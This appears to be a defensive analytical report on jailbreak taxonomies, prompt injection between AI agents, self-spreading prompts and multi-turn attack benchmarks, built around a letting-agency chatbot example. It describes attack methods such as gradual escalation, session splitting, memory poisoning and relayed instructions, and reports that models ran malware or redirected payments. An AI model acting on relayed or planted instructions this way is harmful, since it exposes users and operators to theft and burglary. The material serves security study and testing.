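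Their scale of sophistication doesn't suit conversations. An attack that takes one simple step is rated "low", and one that takes several steps in sequence without specialised techniques is rated "medium". The teenager with the pirate story would therefore rank above someone who sends one cleverly worded prompt copied from the internet. But breaking a request into small steps can allow an unskilled person to succeed. A school that used the scale to judge who might attack its chatbot could underestimate the risk from its pupils.

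The list is more useful as a source of unusual cases. One entry, "second thoughts", covers systems that begin to answer, then withdraw the text when they detect a sensitive topic. The attacker keeps the text that had already appeared. A test that checks only the final state of the chat would count the exchange as a successful refusal.

### One attack under four taxonomies

Suppose the teenager reads each pirate scene before deciding what to ask for next. The table applies four of the taxonomies to that conversation.

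| Taxonomy | Label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Dialogue escalation and strategy refinement | The use of a story |
| Conley and Chang | Crescendo, or role-play if the app speaks as the pirate | Whether the teenager adapted to the replies |
| MITRE | LLM Jailbreak (T0054) | The fact that the attack took several turns, unless someone adds a note |
| OWASP, language-model list | Prompt injection | The number of turns, and the fact that the user is the attacker |

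Li and colleagues give the same two labels to Crescendo, a published attack with this structure. The OWASP label follows from the 2025 list, which counted jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Real Python reports that the 2026 edition kept all ten categories but renamed one and reordered eight.

The word "Crescendo" has three meanings in these sources. For Li and colleagues it is one method among 45, for Conley and Chang it is a family of attacks, and in ATLAS it is another name for multi-turn escalation in general. Two reports that give a success rate for "Crescendo" may therefore have tested different attacks.

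The name "Imposter AI" is also ambiguous. Conley and Chang use it for a template applied to single prompts, while Li and colleagues list "Imposter.AI" as a multi-turn method that divides a goal into smaller questions.

Taxonomies also differ on where to draw the line between jailbreaks and prompt injections. Cisco's framework has separate codes for the two. ATLAS has separate techniques too, but its definition of direct injection includes a user who wants harmful content, so the teenager's attack fits both. OWASP counts jailbreaks as prompt injections, so a company that uses its headings will report more prompt injections than one that counts jailbreaks separately, even if both suffered the same attacks.

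### What falls through

None of these taxonomies properly covers harm without an attacker. ATLAS describes an adversary's acts, and Li and colleagues' four classes assume a harmful goal. OWASP's entry on misinformation comes closest, but the assistant could fail a tenant who smells gas even if everything it says is true. For such cases, the agency has to rely on its own list of outcomes to avoid.

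Repetition is also hard to record. Someone who asks the same question in fifty fresh sessions, without using the refusals to adjust, is not branching, because the attempts are not coordinated. ATLAS mentions that attackers revise their prompts until one works, but its label "LLM Jailbreak" is the same whether the attacker made one attempt or fifty. A record therefore needs to include the attack budget as well as the label.

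The labels also don't distinguish an attacker from an honest user who sends the same messages. "Session splitting" implies a harmful aim, which the log may not show, so a monitor should not apply the label just because the questions fit the pattern.

### Choosing for the job

For a **design review**, the four classes of Li and colleagues are the best starting point, because they direct attention to the sequences that an analyst misses when checking one component at a time. The analyst takes each harmful goal and asks how somebody could pursue it in each of the four ways. For the burglar who wants to enter flat 4, the questions might be:

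- **Escalation:** Which ordinary questions about repairs would make a question about the neighbour's movements look routine?
- **Refinement:** What does the wording of a refusal reveal about what to try next?
- **Branching:** Can the burglar keep several chats open, or go back and take a different path?
- **Splitting:** Which facts could the burglar collect on different days or through different accounts?

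By asking about splitting, the agency can find the combination of harmless answers that the STRIDE review missed. It should ask the same questions about text from outsiders, even though Li and colleagues built the classes from jailbreaks. One uploaded letter could contain half an instruction and a later letter the rest. The agency can then check both OWASP lists for problems that have little to do with the sequence of messages, such as a compromised supplier.

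For testing, tactics are more practical as the main label. A tester can write attacks for each tactic, such as role-play or gradual escalation, and report the results separately, as Conley and Chang recommend. They point out that ATLAS lists what attackers can do but doesn't define how to measure a model's susceptibility. Cisco has an interest in promoting its own framework, but this criticism of ATLAS is fair.

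The tester should also record the class from Li and colleagues, whether the attacker adapted, and the attack budget. Without a record of the class, testers could overlook that a suite of hundreds of conversations has no case of session splitting. Keeping the definitions fixed matters more than which list is chosen, because a change in the labels between two releases could be mistaken for a change in the model.

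For **incident reports**, ATLAS is the best choice because its codes are public and an investigator can arrange them in order. MITRE (2026) used them to investigate OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The investigators matched the observed behaviour to ATLAS techniques, drew the flow of the attack and looked for techniques that attackers depended on. These techniques are good places for a defence because blocking one may stop several attacks.

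Suppose the letting agency discovers that a tenant's uploaded letter made the assistant save a false note, and that a week later the assistant relied on the note to book a visit to flat 4. The report could list the steps like this:

| When | What happened | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The assistant read a hidden instruction in a letter | Prompt injection, indirect (T0051.001) |
| 3 March | It saved a note that the neighbour had approved all visits | Context poisoning, memory (T0080.000) |
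| 10 March | It booked a visit on the strength of the note | AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0053) |

The dates connect two sessions that would look unrelated in separate reports. For a jailbreak such as the pirate conversation, the table would have only one row, because ATLAS has no codes for the turns within the conversation. In that case, the investigator should attach the transcript, mark the turn where the harm occurred and add the class from Li and colleagues.

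A report should also state which edition of a catalogue it uses. OWASP numbers its risks by rank, so most of the numbers refer to different risks in the 2025 and 2026 lists. Excessive agency, for example, moved up to number three in 2026.

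## Modelling conversations between agents

The letting assistant agrees repair times with the plumbing firm's AI agent. That agent has one row on the agency's map of channels, with authority only to propose times. The row needs more work than the others because the agency controls neither the firm's agent nor the text that agent reads before it sends a message.

### What changes when the other speaker is an agent

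Agents talk to each other mainly to hand over work, so many of their messages are requests. The agency can tell its assistant to treat a tenancy document as information only, but that rule wouldn't work for messages from the plumbing agent, whose "please confirm by noon" is a legitimate instruction. The agency has to specify which instructions another agent may give, and the model has to apply those rules to free text.

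A peer agent's identity can also be less certain than a user's. A tenant logs in, but the assistant may know a peer agent only by a name in a message or a directory entry. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models judge who is speaking largely from how a text sounds, so a stranger who writes like a scheduling system may pass for one.

Agents also relay what they have read. The plumbing agent might paraphrase a sentence from a customer's e-mail in a message to the letting assistant. The sentence then appears to come from a business partner, and its origin is lost unless the software recorded it.

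Often no person reads the exchange between agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes approval screens that show what the first agent intends to do but not the payments and database changes that other agents then make. A workflow with five agents can also produce five approval requests for what a person would consider one operation, and reviewers who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

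### One request, from tenant to key

A tenant in flat 2 reports a damp ceiling. The letting assistant acts as the orchestrator, the agent that divides a task and passes parts of it to other agents. It asks the plumbing agent for a visit, gets an answer and makes a booking.

| Message | What the sender may do | How the receiver treats it | Authority gained without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant to assistant: the ceiling is damp | Request repairs to flat 2 | A repair request | None |
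| Assistant to plumbing agent: find a time to look at it | Ask for a visit to flat 2 | A client's request | None |
| Plumbing agent to assistant: Tuesday at ten, through flat 4, whose tenant has agreed | Propose times | Proof that the neighbour consents | The plumbing agent now speaks for the neighbour |
| Assistant to booking tool: book flat 4 and release the key | Pass on requests from people entitled to make them | An order from the agency | An unverified claim now carries the agency's full authority |

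The booking tool checks the agency's credentials, which are valid. Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy, because others can get it to use powers they lack. Chu finds the same assumption across multi-agent systems, where agents trust a peer's messages because of the peer's role or rank.

The plumbing agent may have repeated the claim in good faith after the burglar e-mailed the firm, posing as the neighbour. The agency's log would then show a genuine complaint, a conversation that stayed on topic and an authorised booking. To find the gap, an analyst has to record who sent each message and whose permission it relies on. Here the gap is that nobody checked with the neighbour before the fourth message.

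### Five threats between agents

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers, singles out injected messages and impersonation as the attack channel that multi-agent systems add. Other surveys cover more threats, and together they describe five that an analyst should look for.

An outsider can impersonate a peer that the system already trusts. The burglar might register an agent under a name close to the plumbing firm's, or get a directory to redirect messages meant for the firm. An attacker can also alter a genuine message in transit, for example by controlling a service that relays messages between the agents. The sender's and receiver's logs will then differ, so a defender who has both can detect the change by comparing them.

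That test does not detect a compromised peer. The real plumbing agent sends the message over the proper channel, but it is following someone else's instructions or was set up from the start to favour its owner. Its signature is valid and the two logs match, so the agency can only judge whether the request makes sense and whether this peer is allowed to make it.

Shared memory lets an attacker reach several agents with one false record. Chu cites an experiment in which attackers planted records in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries, and 98.2% of attempts succeeded. A planted record does harm only if an agent later retrieves it and acts on it, so this success rate does not measure the damage.

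The last threat is spread, in which a message also gets its recipient to pass it on. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which malicious prompts copied themselves from agent to agent, and more powerful models carried out the attacks more effectively. Switching to a more capable model may therefore not help, because that model may also be better at following the planted instructions.

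### How the surveys sort them

Chu sorts threats by when the harm occurs and by which part of the system they exploit. Nguyen and colleagues list 193 threats in nine categories of risk. Neither survey uses exactly these five names, so the table gives the nearest heading in each.

| Threat | Chu | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Coordination layer | Identity and provenance |
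| Altered messages | Coordination layer | Injection |
| Compromised peer | Coordination layer | Trust exploitation |
| Poisoned shared memory | Memory layer | Memory poisoning |
| Spread | Coordination layer, then the model itself | Trust exploitation |

Chu's scheme puts four of the five in one layer. A team that has only filtered tool results can see from this that it has no control where agents talk to each other. The scheme is less helpful for choosing that control, because a signature can expose an altered message but does nothing about a compromised peer. The categories of Nguyen and colleagues separate altered messages from compromised peers, but the categories overlap and don't record timing. Chu's scheme does record timing, so if the assistant saved a note that the neighbour in flat 4 had agreed to visits, the scheme would mark the threat as lasting across sessions.

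The two lists also rest on different evidence. Chu classified 116 published papers without a second person to check the labels. Nguyen and colleagues had generative AI propose about 1,700 threats, and a certified specialist reviewed them in a first round. Their list is a good source of ideas for a design review, but an entry on it doesn't show that anyone has made the attack work.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey about robots, classifies an attack by the first trust boundary it crosses and records later steps separately. This rule helps with both schemes. In the flat 4 case, the burglar's entry point is the plumbing firm's mailbox, and the message between the agents is a later step. The agency can't secure the firm's mailbox, so it has to assume that false claims will sometimes arrive through an honest peer. Liu and colleagues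 found few studies of communication between agents.

### The peer-trust study

Lupinacci and colleagues report that 7 of 17 models (41.2%) failed against direct prompt injection, 9 (52.9%) against poisoned retrieval and 14 (82.4%) against requests from a peer agent. These percentages are shares of models, not success rates per attempt.

Each model ran an agent that could use a computer's command line. An attack counted as successful if the agent ran malware that connected back to the researchers' machine. The three tests delivered the same command in different ways:

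- **Direct injection:** the agent received the text of an infected document in its instructions.
- **Poisoned retrieval:** the agent found the command in a document while answering an ordinary user's question.
- **Peer request:** one agent read the poisoned document and asked a second agent to run the command.

Six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Opus, resisted in the first two tests but ran the malware when a peer agent asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a mid-sized Qwen model ran the malware from a retrieved document but refused it from a peer. Only Claude 4 Sonnet resisted in every test.

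Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, reasoning that the agents were built alike in every test, so trust between agents must explain the difference. But the instructions also differed. In the direct test, the researchers asked the agent to judge whether the text was malicious and to run the command only if it seemed safe. In the peer test, they told the second agent in its system prompt that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, but did not ask it to look for malice. That difference alone might make a model comply more often. A fairer test would keep the instructions and the command the same and change only the label identifying the sender.

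The exact figures are also uncertain. One table in the study lists a small Llama 3 model as vulnerable to direct injection and another lists it as resistant, so the count of 7 may be 6. A later version of the study tried six variants of the attack on each of 18 models. Of these, 17 failed under direct injection, 15 under poisoned retrieval and all 18 under a peer's request. Direct injection had overtaken poisoned retrieval, and peer requests now led direct injection by only one model. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how many variants the attacker may try.

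In the later version, the researchers gave the second agent a tool that could only check whether a network address responds. None of the three models they tested in this setting ran a peer's malicious command, because each took only the address from the message. With a tool that had more powerful options, all three ran it. For the letting agency, the actions a peer's message can trigger may matter more than how much the model trusts the peer.

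All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The agency still has good reason to test the peer channel separately, because several models in the study refused a command in one channel but obeyed it in another.

### When a message spreads

A message that gets each recipient to pass it on can behave like an infection. The average number of further agents that each affected agent reaches is

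*R* = peers contacted × chance that the message takes hold.

If each agent contacts five peers and the message takes hold 30% of the time, *R* = 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. Each generation is 1.5 times as large as the last, and the tenth has about 58 agents. If the chance falls to 15%, *R* = 5 × 0.15 = 0.75, and the spread dies out after reaching about four agents on average, including the first. That can still be serious if one of the four makes payments. If a company then lets each agent contact seven peers, *R* rises back above 1, to 1.05, even though no agent has become easier to fool.

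Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Agent Smith* that a single image could compromise a million agents in a simulation. All the agents ran LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images and text, and each had its own character and an album of recent pictures. In each round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked a picture from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the picture.

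The researchers designed a picture that an agent would tend to pick from its album, and that would then lead both that agent and the agent it was talking to to produce harmful text. They put the picture in one agent's album and did nothing more. Nearly all the agents were affected after 27 to 31 rounds.

An album discards its oldest picture when it is full, so an affected agent can recover. Let *c* be the share of agents that hold the picture, β the chance that the asking agent passes it on and γ the chance that a holder loses it in a given round. The share then changes at the rate

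d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*.

The first term is halved because an agent asks in only half of its conversations. A holder passes the picture to β/2 others per round at first and keeps it for 1/γ rounds on average, so *R* = β/(2γ). With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, *R* is 4, and the share of agents holding the picture settles at 1 − 2γ/β, or 75%. If agents discarded the picture at four times this rate, *R* would fall to 1 and the picture would eventually disappear. Gu and colleagues state this condition as β ≤ 2γ, but leave open how to build a practical defence that meets it.

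The size of the network gives little protection because, in their equation, the time an attack needs to spread grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. If every transmission succeeds and no agent recovers, reaching a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

The simulation shows that such spread is possible under conditions that favour it. Real networks contain different models, so an image that works on one may fail on another, and real agents don't meet at random. The finding about albums applies more broadly, because the longer any memory keeps text, the more chances a planted message has to spread.

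### What the arithmetic leaves out

Chance can end an outbreak while few agents are affected. If each affected agent contacts five others and has a 30% chance of affecting each one, *R* is 1.5, but about 32% of outbreaks still die out by themselves. An operator that has seen one planted message stop spreading can't conclude that the next one will too.

The shape of the network can also make an average misleading. Suppose an orchestrator talks to 50 agents that never talk to each other. The 51 agents have about two contacts each on average, so a 30% chance of transmission gives an *R* of about 0.6, which is low enough that we would expect an infection to die out. But if the orchestrator is infected, it infects 15 agents on average in one step. The agency should therefore identify its best-connected agent before it calculates an average. Repeated contact matters too, since an agent that resists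 a message once may accept it the tenth time.

The formula also assumes that an agent is either affected or not, but some attacks work by persuasion. idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), a research news release, describes work at CISPA, a German security research centre, on an agent that keeps pressing one position. Samira Abedini, one of the researchers, says the agent "neither takes control of the other agents nor changes their instructions". Her team adapted the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which social scientists use to describe how opinions change in a group, and found that it fitted the behaviour of language-model agents surprisingly well.

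In a simple version of that model, each agent's next position is

(1 − *s*) × its first position + *s* × the average position of the others,

where *s* is its openness to influence. Suppose three agents are deciding whether a boiler needs replacing, with 0 for no and 1 for yes. The plumbing firm's agent always answers 1, and the other two begin at 0. If their openness is 0.5, they settle at one third, still closer to no. If it is 0.9, they settle at 0.82, and the firm sells a boiler.

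The stubborn agent doesn't need the others to pass anything on, and each of its messages may be a reasonable opinion, so a scan for planted instructions would find nothing. The agency could instead compare the agents' first and last answers to see which agent didn't change its answer. An honest expert might not change its answer either, so the result is a reason to look at the evidence, not proof of an attack.

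### Google's repository, August 2026

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a way to make one AI agent trigger another in the public repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. One agent sorted code changes proposed by outsiders, and anybody could submit text for it to read. Another reviewed code, but only when a trusted collaborator requested it in a comment.

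The sorting agent posted its comments through an account with collaborator status. If an outsider could get it to write a request for a review, the reviewing agent would accept the request, because the check was based on which account had posted the comment. The outsider's words would gain the account's authority when the sorting agent repeated them, much as the claim about flat 4 gained authority when it was passed on.

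Lisichkin, a researcher at the security firm Pillar Security, tested this in a copy of the set-up with his own accounts. The sorting agent ignored his first attempts because it was instructed to follow the project's contributor guidelines. It complied once he presented the request as part of those guidelines. He then showed that an attacker could edit other people's comments and make it look like a reviewer had approved malicious code.

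Some of this had already happened on the real repository. Another researcher had made Google's sorting agent post a harmless marker, and the reviewing agent had approved code changes at a collaborator's request. The flaw was in a live system, but the step from one agent to the other was demonstrated in the test copy, and Lisichkin reports no malicious code reaching the toolkit. He therefore overstates the case when he calls it the first "real-world" exploitation of one agent through another in production.

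Google accepted his report in June and strengthened the repository's defences but paid no reward, on the grounds that a human maintainer still had to merge the code. That reasoning is fair for the attack on code review but applies less well to a second weakness, in a newer pair of agents that Google had added in the meantime. With those agents, an outsider's text could lead to the theft of the shared account's access token without anyone merging anything. Lisichkin could not determine how much damage that token would allow.

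OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, says that Google deleted the vulnerable workflows after the demonstration. The entry, which has an AI-generated summary, also calls the event a breach of obligations to protect intellectual property. Someone counting incidents from such entries could easily record this demonstration as an attack with victims.

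### Trust between protocols, October 2026

A system may check text carefully when it arrives from a tool through the Model Context Protocol, but hardly at all when it passes to another agent through the Agent2Agent protocol. The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026) named attacks that exploit this difference and described three forms. An attacker can enter through a tool and gain powers over other agents, pose as an agent to gain access to tools, or plant text that arrives through one protocol and influences what an agent does through the other.

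At the letting agency, the first form could begin with an attacker planting an instruction in the booking tool's results. The assistant repeats the instruction in a message to the plumbing agent, which follows it because the message comes from a client.

In October, the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated chains in which one component received a planted instruction and passed it on as an ordinary work request. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) also describes two software flaws connected with the disclosure. One, in Google's MCP Toolbox, could make a server contact internal addresses that an outsider should not reach. Google rated it 8 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 1.5.0. The other, in a data-export tool from the security company Rapid7, scored 2.7.

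The headline of that report, that agents have "learned to infect each other", overstates its evidence. The two flaws are conventional bugs in individual programs, and the report names no victims. The chains show that an instruction can cross several components while each does its normal job. Nobody has measured how often current models would pass such an instruction on, so the disclosure provides no value for *R*.

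### Payment platforms, July 2026

Some flaws let an attacker succeed without persuading any model. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) examines three systems that agents use to buy services and make payments: CoralOS, Fetch.ai's uAgents and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). The study lists 33 flaws. Louck calls a flaw structural if an attack on it can succeed whatever model the agent runs, and semantic if success depends on the model.

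| Cause | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The system identifies the caller but doesn't limit what that caller may do | 13 |
| The system checks a payment and carries it out in separate steps, so two requests can pass one check | 9 |
| A secret travels where others can read it, such as in a log | 4 |
| An agent accepts a marketplace listing without checking that it is genuine | 3 |
| The payment address comes from an untrusted source | 3 |
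| A chain that combines three of the other flaws | 1 |

The attack chain on CoralOS begins with a false listing for a payment service. The attacker then takes an agent's secret from the server's log and supplies their own payment address. The transaction is properly signed and leaves a normal record, so an auditor who checks only the signatures would find nothing wrong. According to another Russian news report, *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда* (Antipov, 2026), agents on Fetch.ai's platform find each other through a central directory, but the software doesn't check that an address belongs to the right agent. An attacker can therefore impersonate an agent without writing anything misleading.

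Louck ran only 11 of the 33 structural attacks live, nine on CoralOS and one on each of the other platforms, and reports a 100% success rate for those. Louck established the rest by analysing the code, which can show that a flaw exists but not that it is still present in a company's own installation. The flaws in payment timing caused double payments only when two copies of the payment program ran side by side. Double payments then occurred in 30% to 57% of trials, depending on the delay between check and payment, and reached 100% only when the requests were synchronised.

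The study demonstrated these attacks with test software and describes no theft from a customer. It assumes each platform's default settings. A simple list of permitted payment addresses would block some of the attacks.

Louck tested the semantic part separately, using false listings with instructions for the agent to send the user's payment to the attacker. Louck ran 180 trials on each of eight models.

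| Model | Trials in which it followed the false listing |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | Nearly all |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

Zero failures in 180 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%, which would matter to a business that makes thousands of payments. Results from one test also may not carry over to another. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to run malware for a peer in the study by Lupinacci and colleagues, yet here it redirected the payment every time. A payment instruction may look more routine than a command to install software, which looks dangerous in itself.

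Signed approvals don't rule out attacks either. AP2 records a user's permission in signed documents called mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes two studies of an earlier version of the protocol. In one, malicious text manipulated a shopping agent's rankings and exposed user data even though the mandates were signed. In the other, an attacker could reuse a mandate or attach it to a different transaction without detection. A valid signature shows only that somebody approved a purchase, so an analyst still has to check what the agent had read before it recommended the product and whether the approval belongs to this payment.

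## Measuring how often multi-turn attacks succeed

In December 2025, on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2, the AI-testing software company Promptfoo reported in its *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* that 78.5% of multi-turn attacks on the model had succeeded. Five months later, Conley and Chang reported 23.50% for the same model. An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, that a judge counts as achieved. It depends on the test as much as on the model, so both figures can be correct.

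The letting agency can't use either figure to estimate how often its assistant would help a burglar. It can run its own test, and it can learn from published tests which choices change the result most.

### Five choices to make and report

A tester should settle five things before the first message:

1. **The goals.** Each goal needs an outcome that a judge can check, such as "the tester can state when flat 4 is empty and where the key is". The agency should also include ordinary conversations, because an assistant that refused every request would get a perfect score against attacks.
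2. **The attacker.** The agency can take this from the form it filled in for the burglar.
3. **The budget.** This is the number of turns, retries, restarts and sessions. Without a fixed limit, testers tend to continue when they feel close to success and stop when they get bored.
4. **The judge.** The agency decides who or what judges the result, which replies the judge sees, and whether half an answer counts.
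5. **The target's configuration.** This covers the model version, its reasoning setting, the system prompt, the tools, the filters and the memory. For its own assistant, the agency should test the version that tenants use.

The agency should report all five with the result. For example: "A tester working by hand, with five sessions of ten turns for each goal, achieved 6 of 20 goals against the live assistant, according to two members of staff." The success rate is 30%, but with only 20 goals the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

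The report also has to state whether the percentage is a share of attempts or of goals. Suppose a tester makes five separate attempts at each of 20 goals, and 10 of the 100 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 10%, but the share of goals achieved depends on how the successes are spread. It is 50% if they came from ten different goals and 10% if they all came from two.

Many published tests omit such details. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In their own survey, they avoided comparing figures from papers whose methods differed too much.

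### What budgets and judges do to the ranking

*MT-JailBench*, published in May 2026, measures how much an attack's success rate depends on the test. It runs five published attack methods against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, using the same 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection. The success rate is the share of behaviours for which a judge counts at least one response as a success.

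Each method first ran with the settings its inventors had chosen, up to a limit of 50 exchanges with the target. It then ran under a common budget of ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, the researchers replaced each method's own judge with a stricter rule, under which an attack succeeded only if three automated judges all agreed. Finally, they applied both controls together. These are the results on GPT-5:

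| Method | Original settings | Common budget | Three judges agree | Both controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack looked more than three times as effective as Crescendo under the original settings, but Crescendo did better with both controls. Foot-in-the-Door lost little when its budget shrank, but lost most of its successes when the other judges had to agree. ActorBreaker depended more on its budget because it normally abandons a failing approach and starts another.

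The best method reached a 25.2% success rate with both controls, but this is not GPT-5's true failure rate, because requiring three judges to agree removes some real successes along with the false ones. If each judge independently missed one real success in ten, all three would accept only 0.9³, or about 73%, of the real successes.

Judging the transcripts again afterwards may also be unfair to methods with lenient judges. A method can use its judge's verdict to decide when to stop, so an attack with a lenient judge may end before it has obtained anything a stricter judge would accept. Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door might do better if they used a stricter judge from the start.

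Small differences in the last column may be due to chance. X-Teaming's lead over Crescendo is about 11 behaviours out of 159. On the other three models, Crescendo came first, with 67.3% on GPT-4o, 63.5% on the larger Llama and 45.9% on the smaller one. The controls therefore weaken many published claims, but success rates on these older models remain high.

When comparing methods, giving each one the same budget matters most. An operator estimating its own risk should use the budget of the attacker it expects to face, which for the burglar is more than ten exchanges.

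### One strategy, many attempts

Testers often collect many different strategies to be thorough. *MT-JailBench* compares that approach with repeating a single strategy. One attacker used a new strategy for each run, drawn from a pool prepared in advance. The other used Crescendo's fixed strategy every time, but its messages were partly random, so each run took a different path. Both attackers followed the same rules for retrying and restarting.

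The single strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs. The pool of strategies improved more slowly but eventually reached a similar rate. An evaluator who reports "one strategy" may therefore have searched about as widely as one who reports dozens, so the number of runs belongs in the report. The agency could repeat one good strategy before working through its list of tactics.

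The researchers also swapped parts between methods to see which parts mattered. The way the attacker wrote its messages made the most difference, and in the two strongest methods the attacker wrote each message after reading the previous reply. A combination of parts from two existing methods outperformed both of them on 19 of 21 models. A test that uses only published methods can therefore underestimate what a capable attacker could do.

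### Checking the judge

Language models do most of the judging in large evaluations, because people can't read tens of thousands of conversations. *MultiBreak* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It tested five models with 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful aims, and recorded whether each script worked at least once within one, five and ten tries.

| Target model | One try, Llama Guard | One try, GPT-4o-mini | Ten tries, Llama Guard | Ten tries, GPT-4o-mini |
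|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.3% | 26.6% | 96.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 48.0% | 95.4% | 86.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 63.0% | 93.8% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 69.6% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.8% | 80.4% | 88.4% | 93.2% |

The column headings name the judges. Llama Guard is a model trained to detect unsafe text, while GPT-4o-mini is a general-purpose model. Their results are roughly the same for Gemini but differ by 57 percentage points for the small DeepSeek model. Two newer judges produced one-try rates of 73.5% and 43.9% for the same DeepSeek model, so the results vary widely across all four judges.

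People then rated a sample of the responses. The GPT judge agreed with them on 91% of GPT-4.1-mini's responses but only 13% of DeepSeek's, because it marked as safe most of the DeepSeek responses that people considered harmful. A judge that works well on one model may therefore fail on another, so the tester has to check it against human ratings for each target.

Llama Guard agreed with people on 77% of DeepSeek's responses. A judge that called every response harmful would have agreed with them more often, because people considered at least 87% of the responses harmful. Llama Guard also flagged 60% of the responses that people considered harmless. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.145, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

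Retries make a judge's false alarms more serious. Llama Guard flagged 17.8% of the Gemini responses that people considered harmless. If these errors were independent, a script that never produced anything harmful would still have about an 86% chance (1 − 0.822¹⁰) of counting as a success within ten tries. Real errors probably recur on the same scripts, which would make the effect smaller. Even so, a tester who allows many retries should have a person read the responses flagged as harmful.

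The ten-try results are also below the retry formula's upper limit. For the small DeepSeek model, under the GPT judge, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed about 95% of the time if each had a 26.6% chance, but the measured rate was 77.9%.

*MultiBreak* has high success rates partly because it was built from scripts that had already worked across a group of models. It therefore measures how well proven attacks transfer to other targets, and can't measure how often a new attacker's first idea would work. Its scripts also can't adapt to a target's replies.

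### Single prompts and conversations on 15 commercial models

In May 2026, Conley and Chang published the broadest of these comparisons of single prompts with conversations. They tested 15 closed models, which customers can use only through the provider, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They used 30,090 single prompts (2,006 per model) and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. The table shows eight of the results.

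| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
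| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Single-prompt and multi-turn tests can rank models differently, so neither can replace the other. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were almost equally safe against single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in multi-turn tests. Amazon's three Nova models were weaker against single prompts. Nova 2 Lite failed on about a third of them, yet it had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all 15 models.

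The changes do not measure the effect of adding turns. The 2,006 single prompts can't be matched one for one with only about 97 conversations per model, so the goals and attack techniques may differ as well as the number of turns. Conley and Chang describe their results as comparative rather than causal. They also chose many of the prompts because they were hard to resist, so the rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

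A developer could halve or double its overall measured success rate just by changing the mix of goals. Across all 15 models, the multi-turn success rate was 3.70% for bomb threats and 61.33% for murder. Each figure rests on fewer than 80 attacks, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

A strategy's name is a poor guide to how often it succeeds. Crescendo was the least successful of the five strategy families in this study, at 20.04%, and role-play was the most, at 29.89%. In *MT-JailBench*, however, Crescendo was the strongest method on three of four models with both controls. The two studies used different models, budgets and definitions of Crescendo.

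Grok 4.1 Fast gives the clearest evidence that configuration matters. With reasoning switched on, its multi-turn rate was 44.83 points lower in the same test. Fu and colleagues likewise found that more reasoning made responses to divided requests safer. Other models may respond differently from Grok, but customers should still test the setting they intend to use. Switching off reasoning to save money or time could change a model's safety more than changing provider would.

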